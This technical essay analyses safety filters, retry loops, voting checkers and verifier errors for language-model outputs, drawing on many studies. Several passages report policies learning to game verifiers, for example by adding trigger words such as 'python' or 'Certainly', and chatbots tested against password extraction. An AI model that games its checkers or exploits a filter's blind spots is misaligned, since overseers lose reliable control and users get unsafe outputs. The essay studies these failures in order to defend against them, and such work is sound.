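The theorem also doesn't show that training against rejection drives outputs to the threshold. Whether it does depends on the reward. If every approved output gets the same reward, moving approved outputs further from the threshold doesn't increase it. A second reward for detailed answers could then keep outputs near the threshold. But if the reward rises with every reduction in the risk score, training continues to push outputs away from the threshold after they pass. Ball and Haupt's main results compare Boundary Guidance with untuned models, not with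 a policy trained to avoid rejection, so they don't settle this question.

#### The results

The reward in the main experiment was

R = u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a reward model's rating of helpfulness and t is the probability of harm according to Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier. Ball and Haupt trained four models with reinforcement learning on 7,880 prompts. About half were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, and the rest were ordinary instructions and harmful questions. GPT-4.1 then rated what the whole system delivered, with each refusal counting as completely harmless and completely unhelpful.

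| Model | Harm score, untuned | Harm score, trained | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The changes in helpfulness for the 7B and 14B models could be due to chance. However, training moved scores away from the threshold. On jailbreak prompts, the share of the 7B model's replies scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%.

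The larger models did about as well without the helpfulness term, but the smallest began to refuse almost everything. With a weaker classifier, ShieldGemma-2B, in place of Llama Guard, training without the helpfulness term cut the 7B model's harm score from 0.46 to 0.11 but also lowered its helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10.

Another variant rewarded clearly unsafe replies whenever the prompt was unsafe, on the theory that the filter would catch them more easily. Harm scores rose for three of the four models, from 0.19 to 0.29 for the 7B model. The replies became more explicit, and the filter still missed some of them.

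#### What changes if the system redraws

A blatantly unsafe output does no harm in a blocking system if the filter catches it, but in a retry loop it leads to another draw. Training a policy to produce outputs that are either clearly safe or blatantly unsafe could therefore make a blocking system safer but a retry loop less safe.

Suppose half of a policy's outputs for some prompt are unsafe, and the filter approves 10% of the unsafe outputs and 90% of the safe ones. After training, the unsafe outputs are easier to recognise, so the filter approves only 2% of them, but 90% of the policy's outputs are now unsafe. The table gives the probability that the system delivers an unsafe output.

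| Retry limit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (blocking) | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| None | 10.0% | 16.7% |

Training cuts the false-pass rate to a fifth but multiplies the odds of an unsafe draw by nine, so a larger share of the approved outputs is unsafe. Blocking hides this because the system now refuses most of the time. Whether Ball and Haupt's models would behave this way depends on which extreme their scores moved towards, but the share of scores outside 0.1 to 0.9 counts both extremes together.

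Training a policy for a retry loop should instead move its outputs only towards the safe end, for example with a reward that falls as t rises. Neither that reward nor Boundary Guidance distinguishes safe outputs from unsafe ones that the filter confidently passes. Under Boundary Guidance, an unsafe reply with a score of 0.01 gets the same 0.49 bonus as a safe reply with that score. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method may produce more outputs on which the classifier is confidently wrong.

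### Training a policy through its filter

Robotics researchers have argued for the opposite approach, leaving the filter running while the policy learns. Training then includes the filter's interventions, so the policy can learn to act in ways that seldom trigger them.

#### What the theorem requires

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not reduce performance. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. As with a shield, an action is safe only if the robot can still avoid failure forever afterwards. The filter is treated as part of the environment, so the policy learns in a world where every action has a safe effect.

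This filter leaves a policy unchanged if it proposes only safe actions, so every safe policy performs the same with the filter as without it. The filter also ensures that the robot executes only safe actions, whatever the policy proposes. The best result possible with the filter is therefore the same as the best result of any safe policy without it. A policy that is within ε of this optimum in training stays within ε of it in use, provided the robot keeps the same filter and starts in a state from which it can avoid failure.

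The proof that learning converges does not carry over directly to a retry loop. Oh and colleagues' filter is a fixed rule that maps each state and proposed action to an executed action. A retry loop draws the replacement action from the policy itself, so the filtered environment changes as the policy learns. With a perfect filter and no retry limit, the best achievable result is still the same, because a safe policy never needs a redraw.

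The learning algorithm also has to use the probabilities with which the loop executes actions. With unlimited retries, the probability of an approved action is π/Z, where Z is the acceptance rate. If the algorithm uses π instead and rewards are positive on average, its updates also push the policy towards a higher acceptance rate, whether or not the approved actions are safe. Subtracting the expected reward in each state first, a common technique, removes this push.

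Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to stay inside a square wall and, in one task, also avoid pillars. The first filter relied on a learned critic's score. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and approved the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as standing still. With the simulating filter, the car had no violations during training in any of five runs per task. Errors in the critic's scores led to some violations with the first filter, but fewer than with either of two methods that used no filter. Final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

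#### What happens with learned filters

Wu and colleagues also used their touchdown game to compare training through a filter with adding the same filter later. The table compares their method with standard early termination, which ends a training episode as soon as the robot breaks a safety rule.

| Training and use | Both attack: wins | Both attack: safe games | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe games |
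|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in training and use | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination, no filter | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter in use only | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |

In the game with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training lowered the early-termination robot's win rate by 22 points without making it safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some states, so the filter keeps interrupting them. Their theorem again assumes perfect filters and covers only opponents that play safely. Violations in 10–12% of games show that the learned filter was not perfect.

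Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of training through the filter more cleanly. In their driving task, a policy trained without the filter's interventions but deployed with them earned a reward of 9.0, compared with 19.2 for a policy trained through the filter, and 98.4% of its episodes were safe, compared with 100%. When they froze a trained filter and trained a new policy through it, the pair performed nearly as well as the original pair, so the filter did not depend on the particular policy it was trained with.

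On a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, the full method kept the robot out of protected areas in 99.95% of 4,096 walking episodes and retained 97% of the reward earned without a filter. Zhang and colleagues state that the optimality result does not guarantee this robot's safety, because its filter only approximates a perfect one.

Another of their tests resembled a retry loop. They replaced the filter's correction network with a search. Whenever the critic rejected the proposed action, the search sampled 1,025 actions and chose the approved one closest to the original proposal. In the driving task, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 96.9%. The policy had trained with the correction network, so switching to the search may have contributed to the drop. The critic's errors on the sampled actions may also have contributed.

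The same training signal can lead a policy to work with a filter or to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues reward the policy only for its task, so training would favor an unsafe shortcut that the critic wrongly approves. Their main protection is to keep training the critic on what the robot does. If the policy starts using the shortcut, the violations appear in the critic's data and can raise its risk estimate. A text classifier with fixed weights isn't corrected this way, because a harmful reply doesn't automatically produce a failure signal as a collision does.

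### When false passes become training data

Gupta and Joshi's survey shows what can happen when nothing corrects the verifier. In the studies it covers, a policy earns a reward for each approved answer. With a false-pass rate f and a false-block rate g, a wrong answer earns f on average and a correct one earns 1 − g. The difference is

J = 1 − f − g

If errors are random and J is above zero, training favours correct answers. This is also the condition under which unlimited retrying is better than an unfiltered draw.

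Policies can tolerate many random errors, but the tolerance varies between models. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which reduced J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% correct, compared with 76% when the rewards were accurate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30% of the rewards, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

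Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In a controlled test, the verifier approved any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%. The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger before training and how much reward it gained from using it. The policy did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time. When a model acting as judge had a naturally occurring flaw, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

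Some systematic errors do not grow in this way. Weak programming tests inflated one policy's training reward by about eight points but barely changed its accuracy on new tasks. False passes did not become more common over 800 training steps, perhaps because the wrong programs that passed shared no feature that the policy could learn to repeat.

In one study, training the verifier on phrases known to fool it reduced its false passes from an average of 655 per training run to 42. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained verifier 9–31% of the time, much as attackers could still fool Redwood's injury filter after adversarial training. The surveyed experiments mostly concern mathematics and code, and nearly all used Qwen models, so the figures may not apply to safety filters.

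#### Fine-tuning on approved outputs

A developer can also collect approved outputs and fine-tune the policy to imitate them. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each harmful prompt, they added an instruction to refuse, sampled a reply, and kept it if Llama Guard 3 approved it. They then trained the model to give the kept replies without the instruction. On the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, the share of harmful replies from Qwen3-4B fell from 38% to 10%, while its average score on reasoning tests rose from 74% to 77%.

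Lee and colleagues measured harm with Llama Guard 3, the same classifier that had selected the training data. If it misses some kinds of unsafe reply, it could have approved them for training and then counted them as safe in the test. The large improvement is probably partly real, but a different classifier or human raters would give better evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier limits the quality of the method.

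They also tried leaving out the instruction, drawing five replies per prompt and keeping the prompt only if all five passed. The average of Qwen3-8B's harmful-reply and over-refusal rates rose from 19.6% to 21.3%, compared with 4.5% for the full method. The rule discards the prompts the model could learn most from. A prompt whose replies pass 90% of the time is kept 59% of the time, while one whose replies pass 20% of the time is kept about once in 3,000. Keeping the first approved reply would retain more hard prompts, but approved replies to those prompts are the most likely to be false passes.

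A simple example shows how a blind spot spreads through this kind of training. Suppose that on some prompt, 89% of a policy's outputs are recognisably unsafe, and the filter rejects them all. Another 1% are unsafe but fall in the filter's blind spot, so it approves them all. The remaining 10% are safe, and the filter approves 90% of them. In each round, the developer trains the policy to reproduce the approved outputs exactly.

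| Rounds of training | Recognisably unsafe | Blind spot | Safe | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% |

After the first round of training, the share of the policy's own outputs that are unsafe falls from 90% to 10%. But the share of requests on which a blocking system delivers an unsafe output rises from 1% to 10%. With an unlimited retry loop, that share rises only from 10% to 11%, because training has already had much the same effect as retrying. The unchanged filter's measured false-pass rate rises from 1.1% to 100% because the only unsafe outputs left are ones it cannot detect. The share of outputs in this blind spot keeps growing in later rounds because the filter rejects some safe outputs but none in the blind spot.

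A few false passes can also affect later training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which cheated the verifier. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began cheating within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed. Selecting the examples by true performance instead of the verifier's reward removed the effect.

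### A classifier refitted on samples it selects

The feedback can also run the other way, when a classifier's predictions determine which data it learns from next. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where this does not make the classifier's errors keep growing. The classifier predicts whether a robot could stay safe if it started in a given condition, such as at a certain speed on an icy road. The training program deliberately practises on conditions that the classifier labels impossible, then refits the classifier to the results.

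A label is reliable only if the robot stayed safe. The simulation has no randomness, so a success shows that staying safe under that condition is possible, whereas a failure may only mean that the policy wasn't good enough. The program therefore stores every condition under which the robot has stayed safe and uses these for a fixed share α of the classifier's training data. The rest comes from new attempts.

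Consider a stored condition, and let d be its frequency among the stored conditions, ρ its frequency among new attempts and F the current policy's failure rate on it. After a refit, the classifier gives the condition this probability of being impossible:

F × (1 − α)ρ / (αd + (1 − α)ρ)

Since the condition is known to be possible, this probability is the classifier's error. It is never larger than F. If the classifier wrongly labels the condition impossible, the program practises on it more, which raises ρ and brings in more failures. The stored successes counteract this. So and colleagues solve for the point at which further refits change nothing, with the policy held fixed. Even if the current policy fails everywhere, the remaining error at that point is at most

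max(0, 1 − α × d/p)

where p is the condition's frequency in the original, unselected distribution.

The limit depends on how much weight the stored successes receive and how common the condition is among them. Suppose the robot has stayed safe on a quarter of all conditions, spread evenly, so that d/p is 4. With α = 0.2, the remaining error on those conditions is at most 20%, and with α = 0.25 it is zero. If the stored conditions cover 80% of the total, d/p is only 1.25, and α = 0.2 gives a limit of 75%. For a condition that the robot has never survived, d is zero and the formula does not limit the error.

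This analysis puts a limit on false blocks. It rules out false passes by assuming that an impossible condition never produces a success and that the classifier fits its data exactly. A safety filter that learns from its own approvals can't rely on this, because an approved output may still be unsafe. If false passes entered the store of confirmed examples, the rule that keeps the classifier from forgetting its successes would also preserve its mistakes. Removing those mistakes requires labels from a source that does not share the filter's errors.

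## When to stop retrying, and what additional checkers can add

The basic loop counts rejections only to enforce the retry limit. A long run of rejections is also evidence that the prompt has a low acceptance rate, so a system can use the count to stop earlier. It can also add more checkers, which help only if they catch mistakes that the original filter misses.

### What a run of rejections reveals

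Suppose 1% of prompts are hard and the rest are easy. As in the earlier calculations with the injury filter's error rates, the acceptance rate Z is 0.0083 for hard prompts and 0.73 for easy ones. The filter rejects a draw with probability 0.9917 on a hard prompt and 0.27 on an easy one, so each rejection multiplies the odds that the prompt is hard by 0.9917/0.27, or about 3.7. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to about 1 to 2 (a probability of 33%) after three rejections, and reach almost 7 to 1 (87%) after five.

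The 1% is a guess about future traffic that a developer would have to base on past requests. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026), which uses a similar calculation to save computation, leaves open what happens when this starting estimate is biased. In this example, the result is fairly insensitive to the estimate, since a tenfold error in the share of hard prompts changes it by slightly less than two rejections.

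Real acceptance rates vary continuously instead of taking two values. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, work out this case for models that attempt many problems. After n failures, the weight of each possible success rate p shrinks by a factor of (1 − p)^n. If the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

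α / (α + β + n)

If every success rate is equally common at the start, α and β are both 1, and the chance that the next try succeeds falls from one in two to one in twelve after ten failures.

Meir and colleagues propose trying each problem once, moving on, and returning to the failures only after trying everything else. On a set of real software issues, this solved as many issues as working on each one to completion, with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. A developer collecting approved outputs for a training set could do the same, but a chatbot can't skip a user's question and answer a different user's instead. Meir and colleagues also count the problems solved without subtracting for false passes, so their result shows when retrying is inefficient but not when it is dangerous.

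### When another draw is worth making

Let r be the cost of a refusal and h the cost of delivering an unsafe output, with a safe output costing nothing. Given the rejections so far, let v be the probability that the next draw is safe and approved, and u the probability that it is unsafe and approved. A safe approval saves the cost of a refusal, r. An unsafe approval replaces that cost with the larger cost h. If each draw also costs c in computation and delay, another draw is worth making when

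v × r > u × (h − r) + c

If c is negligible, this simplifies to

u / (u + v) < r / h

The left side is the probability that the next output is unsafe, given that the filter approves it. The system should therefore stop retrying when that probability reaches the ratio of the harm of a refusal to the harm of a false pass. If a false pass is 1,000 times as bad as a refusal, the cutoff is 0.1%.

This is a version of a rule from selective prediction, the study of when a classifier should decline to answer, which goes back to work by C. K. Chow. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) applies the rule to language models, which should abstain when the expected loss of the best available answer is at least as high as the loss from abstaining.

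The table applies the rule to the mixture of hard and easy prompts. The last column gives the value of h/r above which another draw does more harm than good.

| Rejections so far | Chance that the prompt is hard | Chance that the next approved output is unsafe | Break-even h/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.004% | 26,000 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.007% | 15,000 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.02% | 5,600 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.06% | 1,700 |
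| 4 | 65% | 0.2% | 500 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.7% | 140 |
| 6 | 96% | 2% | 45 |
| Many | 100% | 9.7% | 10 |

When h/r is 1,000, the system should make at most four draws before using its fallback. When h/r is 100, it should make at most six. Below about 10, the risk never justifies stopping, and only computation and delay limit the number of draws. Above 26,000, the system should not deliver even an output approved on the first draw. Each rejection makes it more likely that the prompt is hard, so once a draw is not worth making, no later draw is either. The system therefore needs to consider only the next draw when deciding whether to stop.

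A limit of four gives up little usefulness. The next table shows what happens across all requests.

| Retry limit | Requests that end in an unsafe output | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (blocking) | 0.003% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 0.4% |

Going from one draw to four removes most refusals and doubles a very small risk. Going from four to 100 multiplies the risk by ten and avoids only about one more refusal per hundred requests.

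The best retry limit depends on the filter's false-pass rate on hard prompts, which developers rarely know. If the filter approved 1% of unsafe outputs on those prompts instead of 0.08%, the best limit at h/r = 1,000 would fall from four draws to two. The number of rejections also can't distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones that the filter wrongly rejects, although an approved output would be much safer on the harmless ones. Earlier rejections still count as evidence when a user resends a refused prompt, so a system that resets its count with each request would lose much of the protection.

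Most published stopping rules consider only the computation that sampling uses. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores each output with a reward model, updates an estimate of how the scores are distributed, and stops when the expected improvement in the best score is no more than a penalty for the computation another draw would use. On reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-7B needed an average of 6.5 draws instead of 32, and its accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 54.0%. But the rule draws more when scores vary more. If the variation comes from unsafe outputs that the reward model sometimes scores too highly, the rule keeps sampling on the prompts where a high score is least reliable.

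### Letting several checkers vote

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) combines retrying with repeated checks. A language model writes an output, and n copies of a checking model judge it separately. The checkers sample their reasoning at random, so they can disagree about the same output. If enough of them disapprove, the system draws a new output, and it continues until one passes.

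The method has two settings, the number of checkers n and the number of approvals k that an output needs. To choose them, a developer estimates four quantities:

- b, the share of outputs that are bad
- a_g, the probability that one checker approves a good output
- a_b, the probability that one checker approves a bad output
- c_r, the cost of one check relative to the cost of writing one output

If a checker approves an output with probability a, the probability that at least k of n approve it is

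p(a) = sum over i from k to n of C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n−i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. The vote then acts as a single filter with a false-pass rate of p(a_b) and a false-block rate of 1 − p(a_g). The earlier formulas for unlimited retrying give its acceptance rate Z and the share of delivered outputs that are bad, b × p(a_b) / Z. The average cost per delivered output is (1 + n × c_r) / Z, measured in units of one unchecked output. A program can try many pairs of n and k and keep the cheapest pair that meets a target failure rate.

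This estimator treats all bad outputs as equally easy to recognise. A second estimator uses each sampled output's own approval rate and averages over the sample. It usually predicts more failures, because it accounts for bad outputs that checkers approve unusually often.

#### Two small experiments

The 2024 version tested a customer-service chatbot, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, that had to keep a password secret from a user trying to extract it. Watts and Sokol added a mathematics task in an expanded version, presented at a workshop in August 2026. In that task, GPT-4o-mini must not give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. Both tests used six checkers and ran until the system had approved 1,000 outputs.

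| | Mathematics | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs without checks | 62% | 22% |
| One checker approves a bad output | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| One checker approves a good output | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| Failure rate, first estimator | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Failure rate, second estimator | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Failure rate, observed | 15.6% | 3.2% |

The expanded version defines k as the number of approvals required and sets it to 4. But the published predictions match the formula only if three approvals out of six are enough, as under the 2024 rule of redrawing after four disapprovals. If the system required four approvals, the first estimator would predict failure rates of 3.7% and 0.35%.

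The password result also agrees with the first estimator less well than the table suggests. The system wrote 1,137 replies. It correctly rejected 136 unsafe ones, wrongly rejected one safe one, and passed 32 unsafe ones. So 19% of the 168 unsafe replies passed the vote, while the first estimator implies that 8% should. The overall failure rate was near the prediction only because fewer replies were unsafe in this run, 15% instead of 22%. The second estimator comes much closer, implying a false-pass rate of about 16%. Some unsafe replies were evidently more likely to pass than others.

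#### Does failure fall exponentially with cost?

Watts and Sokol report that, with the best choices of n and k, the predicted failure rate falls exponentially as cost increases. Under the second estimator, each tenfold drop requires an additional 9.9 units of cost on the mathematics task and 13.4 on the password task. At those rates, a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost only 109 times as much as unchecked outputs on the mathematics task and 160 times as much on the password task.

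As the number of checkers, n, grows, the share that approve an output gets closer to that output's approval rate. Suppose checkers approve some good outputs 95% of the time and no bad output more than 60% of the time. If an output needs approval from 80% of the checkers to pass, the chance that a bad output passes falls exponentially with n, while the amount of checking grows only in proportion to n.

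The proof requires the output with the highest approval rate to be safe. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible replies is enormous. Their password estimates rest on 11 unsafe replies, which is too few to support a claim about one failure in a trillion. If one in five unsafe replies were of a kind that checkers almost always approve, a sample of 11 would have a 9% chance of containing none.

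The proof also doesn't account for how often the policy writes the output most likely to be approved. In the limit, the vote rejects nearly everything else. If the policy writes that output once in a million draws, the system needs about a million draws to deliver one output, and it must run a full set of checks on each draw. The failure rate still falls exponentially with compute, but possibly too slowly for the method to be useful.

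### Errors that every checker makes

Votes by copies of one model are independent only in the sense that each copy samples its reasoning separately for a given output. If the model approves that output 90% of the time, a majority of nine copies approves it 99.9% of the time. Voting reduces the randomness in the verdict but doesn't correct the model when its usual verdict is wrong.

A short calculation shows how a shared blind spot limits the benefit. Suppose every checker approves the same 1% of unsafe outputs. Each one approves the other unsafe outputs 20% of the time and safe outputs 95% of the time, independently of the rest. All n checkers have to approve an output before the system delivers it. The false-pass rate is then

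f = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2^n

The table compares this with a prediction that treats all errors as independent. The last column assumes that 22% of the policy's outputs are unsafe and that the system retries without limit.

| Checkers | f, if errors were independent | f, with the shared blind spot | Safe outputs approved | Delivered outputs that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 20.8% | 95% | 5.8% |
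| 3 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 86% | 0.59% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 77% | 0.37% |
| 10 | 0.00002% | 1.0% | 60% | 0.47% |

Three checkers help a great deal, but ten are worse than five because the extra checkers reject more safe outputs and almost none of the remaining unsafe ones. Even if the checkers approved every safe output, 0.28% of deliveries would still be unsafe. For a prompt where 99% of the policy's outputs are unsafe, the same 1% blind spot raises that minimum to 50%.

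*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the general condition for majority votes. With unlimited retries, extra votes make an approved answer less reliable if they raise the approval rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

Eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Replacing a single vote by a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine such votes raised the approval of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers only from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, majority voting approved a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single vote did, and slightly more correct ones. With 64 candidates per question, it raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

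#### How much checkers overlap

Repeated votes from one model add the least. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models several times which of two answers was better. The errors of repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found larger gains when models checked long research reports and records of coding agents, but most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

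Different models overlap less, though still heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli measures the value of a panel of m judges with the formula

effective votes = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

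where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. As m grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With the measured correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6 independent votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included a test of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on comparisons of safe and unsafe replies. Each model was right about 71% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.60. Those figures imply that when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 72% of the time. The fact that a checker comes from a different developer is therefore weak evidence that its errors are independent.

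The study of research reports and coding agents is more hopeful, finding that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% to 21%. If this is the number of shared errors divided by the number made by either model, a second model would repeat roughly three in ten of the first one's errors. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since whether a report meets a stated requirement is more clear-cut than which of two replies is safer.

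### Comparing the ways to reduce risk

Voting is one of several changes a developer can make. The alternatives rely on different assumptions and impose different costs.

| Change | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Unsafe outputs rarely get the filter's very best scores | More false blocks, and more draws per delivery |
| Lower retry limit | Long runs of rejections mostly come from dangerous prompts | More refusals, including on harmless prompts |
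| Different second filter | It catches many of the first filter's false passes | Another check per approved candidate, and its own false blocks |
| Human review after repeated rejection | Reviewers judge better than the filter, and the user can wait | Labour and delay |

A stricter threshold works well when the system can retry many times, as with Redwood's injury filter, but with few tries it can lower the success rate. In data that Iyengar analysed, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of software issues with one attempt and no filter. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's method set a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. It counted a wrong fix as no worse than no fix, so a safety system would need stricter thresholds than these for any number of tries. No threshold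 helps with unsafe outputs that get top scores.

Lowering the retry limit needs no new model and works even when the filter has blind spots, because the policy gets fewer chances to hit one. In the earlier example, lowering the limit from 100 to four raises refusals from 0.4% to 1.5% of requests. About a third of those refusals are on easy prompts.

The value of a second filter depends on how many of the first filter's false passes it also approves. On the hard prompt, unlimited retrying with the first filter alone delivers an unsafe output 9.7% of the time. Suppose a second filter rejects 10% of the safe outputs that the first approves. If it also approves 70% of the first filter's false passes, the rate of unsafe outputs falls only to 7.7%. If it approves 30% of them, the rate falls to 3.5%. The measured overlaps for language-model judges lie near both ends of this range, though they combine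 false passes with false blocks.

A good second filter should also differ from the policy. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check their own and one another's answers. Accuracy improved most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own answers. Stronger models were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models and small open ones shared few errors, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so requiring a small model's approval would block many safe outputs.

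Human review after repeated rejection mainly makes the system more useful, because the reviewer answers some of the requests that the system would have refused. The safety gain comes from stopping early, and review at that point does not catch false passes on earlier tries. With a limit of four in the example, about 15,000 of every million requests would reach a reviewer, which is 500 hours of work at two minutes each. Harder material takes longer. The study of research reports and coding agents needed about 500 hours to label 2,458 cases, roughly 12 minutes each, and its two groups of annotators agreed on only 90% of the labels. Reviewers therefore add errors of their own, and they cannot help a user who needs an answer within seconds.

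### What an operator should measure

The most useful number is the share of delivered outputs that are unsafe, broken down by the try on which the filter approved them. In the example with a limit of 100, about 1% of deliveries come from the fifth try or later, but they include 90% of the unsafe ones. A reviewer who labels 1,000 random deliveries would expect to find fewer than one unsafe output if the sample comes from all deliveries, and about 50 if it comes only from those approved on the fifth try or later.

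An operator should therefore label a larger share of late approvals. The overall failure rate is the average of the groups' failure rates, weighted by each group's share of all deliveries. The figures for each group also give the probability used in the stopping rule, so the operator doesn't have to guess which prompts are hard.

*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled data in a similar way. Its system draws 16 replies and estimates how likely a reply is to be harmful given the filter's verdict. It then chooses at random among the replies below a risk limit, or refuses if there are none. An operator could make the same estimate separately for each number of rejections. In the paper's chatbot experiment, another model supplied the labels, so the estimate would miss any errors that this model shares with the filter. People should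 therefore label at least some of the outputs.

To make these calculations possible, the system has to record more than the delivered output. For each request, a useful log contains:

- the number of tries and whether the system used its fallback
- the score of every candidate, and the text of at least a sample of the rejected ones
- each checker's individual vote, from which the operator can calculate the correlation between errors
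- the versions of the policy and the filter, and the threshold
- any verdict that the program could not read, and what it did instead

How a program handles unreadable verdicts can change the results. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which judges debated their verdicts, the program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. It did not log how often this happened, so the researchers could not tell how much of the apparent improvement came from the debate.

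A sample of the rejected candidates also needs labels, to show how many were false blocks. Average error rates can mislead here too. When Iyengar pooled the judges' accuracy across all GPQA questions, the predicted gain from nine votes with 64 candidates was 10.0 points, about twice the measured gain. The prediction was too high because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty.

The operator has to repeat the measurements whenever the policy changes, because the filter's error rates can change too. If the filter gives a score, resetting its threshold can correct part of the change. In Iyengar's analysis of mathematics answers, 16 of 19 reward models approved more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one when the threshold was fixed. After Iyengar adjusted the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed,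 only nine of the 19 approved more wrong answers from the larger model.
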